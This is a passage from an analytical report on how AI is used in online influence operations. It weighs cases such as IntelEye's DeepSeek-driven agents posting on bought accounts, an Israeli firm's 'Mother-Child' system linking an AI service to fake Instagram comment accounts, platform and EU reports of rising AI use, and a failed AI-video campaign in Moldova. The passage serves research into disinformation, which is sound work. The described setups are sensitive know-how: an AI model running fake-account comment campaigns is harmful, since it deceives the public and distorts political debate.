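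One of the Israeli firms was IntelEye, founded in Tel Aviv in 2023 by former employees of the spyware maker NSO Group. A US security official said that its agents had created thousands of accounts, which responded to discussions of Israel's coming election and posted both for and against Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu. But the firm's co-founder, Maor Sellek, said that IntelEye had bought 10,000 existing accounts and handed them to agents running on the Chinese model DeepSeek, according to *NYT*, The Jerusalem Post's summary of the investigation. Only about 1,000 of the accounts worked, and their comments did little to boost engagement. Sellek described the project as defensive research and denied that the company runs influence campaigns.

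The dispute over purpose affects whether the case counts as an influence operation. Posting on both sides is consistent with testing the technology, but also with trying to inflame an argument. The dispute over the accounts affects how much the AI did autonomously. If IntelEye bought them, people did the part of the work that platforms make hardest, and nine in ten of the purchases still failed. This suggests that getting usable accounts remains an obstacle even for a technically skilled firm.

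Meta's report describes another Israeli operation, which Meta considered a business working for several clients. Meta didn't name the company. In an arrangement the operators called "Mother-Child", they connected a commercial AI service to clusters of fake accounts, which automatically wrote relevant comments under posts from the network's main pages. The network had 1,044 Instagram accounts and targeted at least eight countries, not including Israel. Automating comments at this scale saves a lot of labour, but people still created the brands, chose the targets and wrote tailored messages for different clients, so an AI agent wasn't running the whole campaign.

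The autonomy threshold has therefore not been met. There may be enough unrelated operators, but nobody has published logs showing how long the agents worked or how often people stepped in. Meta wrote in August that it had not yet seen agents "deployed extensively at scale" by threat actors. Two Six Technologies found that operators on X were not widely using agents to create accounts, and suggested that the operators might lack the skill or that X's defences might be stopping them. In the two operations that OpenAI disclosed on October 8, people still did most of the planning and dealt with the outlets and researchers involved.

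Still, the next change is likely to be greater autonomy. The models needed to run autonomous campaigns are free, and a provider can't withdraw them. Kyle Crichton, who studies AI and cybersecurity at Georgetown University's CSET, told the *Times* that campaigns led by AI agents would probably become more common because agents can work at scale and blend in with human users.

### Use, reach and effect in 2026

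The evidence for a rise in use is much stronger. Meta went from reporting AI in some networks to reporting it in all of them, and the EU's count of incidents involving AI more than tripled between 2024 and 2025. TikTok also reported during 2026 that operators were using AI to create accounts and content, according to *Iran, China use AI to sway social apps*. None of these sources kept its methods and rules strictly constant, so the formal threshold has not been met. But they look for different things on different platforms, so better detection could produce the same trend in all of them only through several unrelated improvements. The share of known operations using AI has very probably risen by more than 10 percentage points since 2024.

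Reach hasn't risen in the same way. All 12 networks in Meta's August report used AI, but their followings varied widely. One run from France and Spain, probably for Russian clients, had about 184,200 followers on its Facebook pages after spending around $21,400 on adverts. The Burke Institute's network spent $6,400 and had about 200 followers each on Facebook and Instagram. Since both used AI, something else must explain most of the difference. The larger network first built an audience with patriotic adverts that avoided politics, then added political posts to those people's feeds.

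Follower counts are also an uncertain measure of how many real people follow an account. When researchers at NATO StratCom COE bought fake comments for adverts on several platforms, Instagram let through more than three times as many as they had expected, while TikTok blocked all of them. The test is a reason for caution about the Iranian network's 79,400 followers, although it covered comments rather than followers.

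On X, Two Six Technologies found that the typical account drew one like, share or other reaction for every 3 to 50 posts in all three years. About 15 pro-Russian accounts a year had tens of thousands of followers and averaged 17 to 22 reactions per post, though some of those reactions came from other fake accounts. Dark Clark's Category 5 rating is weak evidence of AI-assisted reach, because a model had little to do with the story that spread. The Iranian articles in Bogus Bylines are better evidence, but one such operation can't show that the share has risen.

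There is hardly any effect to measure. DFRLab's *TikTok accounts use AI-generated videos to incite anti-government protests in Moldova* (2026) identified at least 25 accounts that used AI-generated content to attack President Maia Sandu and her party. The accounts urged people to join protests on March 25, but the protests didn't take place. The campaign may have failed because Moldovan police were already watching it or because few viewers wanted to march. If a crowd had turned up, an analyst would still have needed to find out how many of those people had seen the videos and how many would have come anyway.
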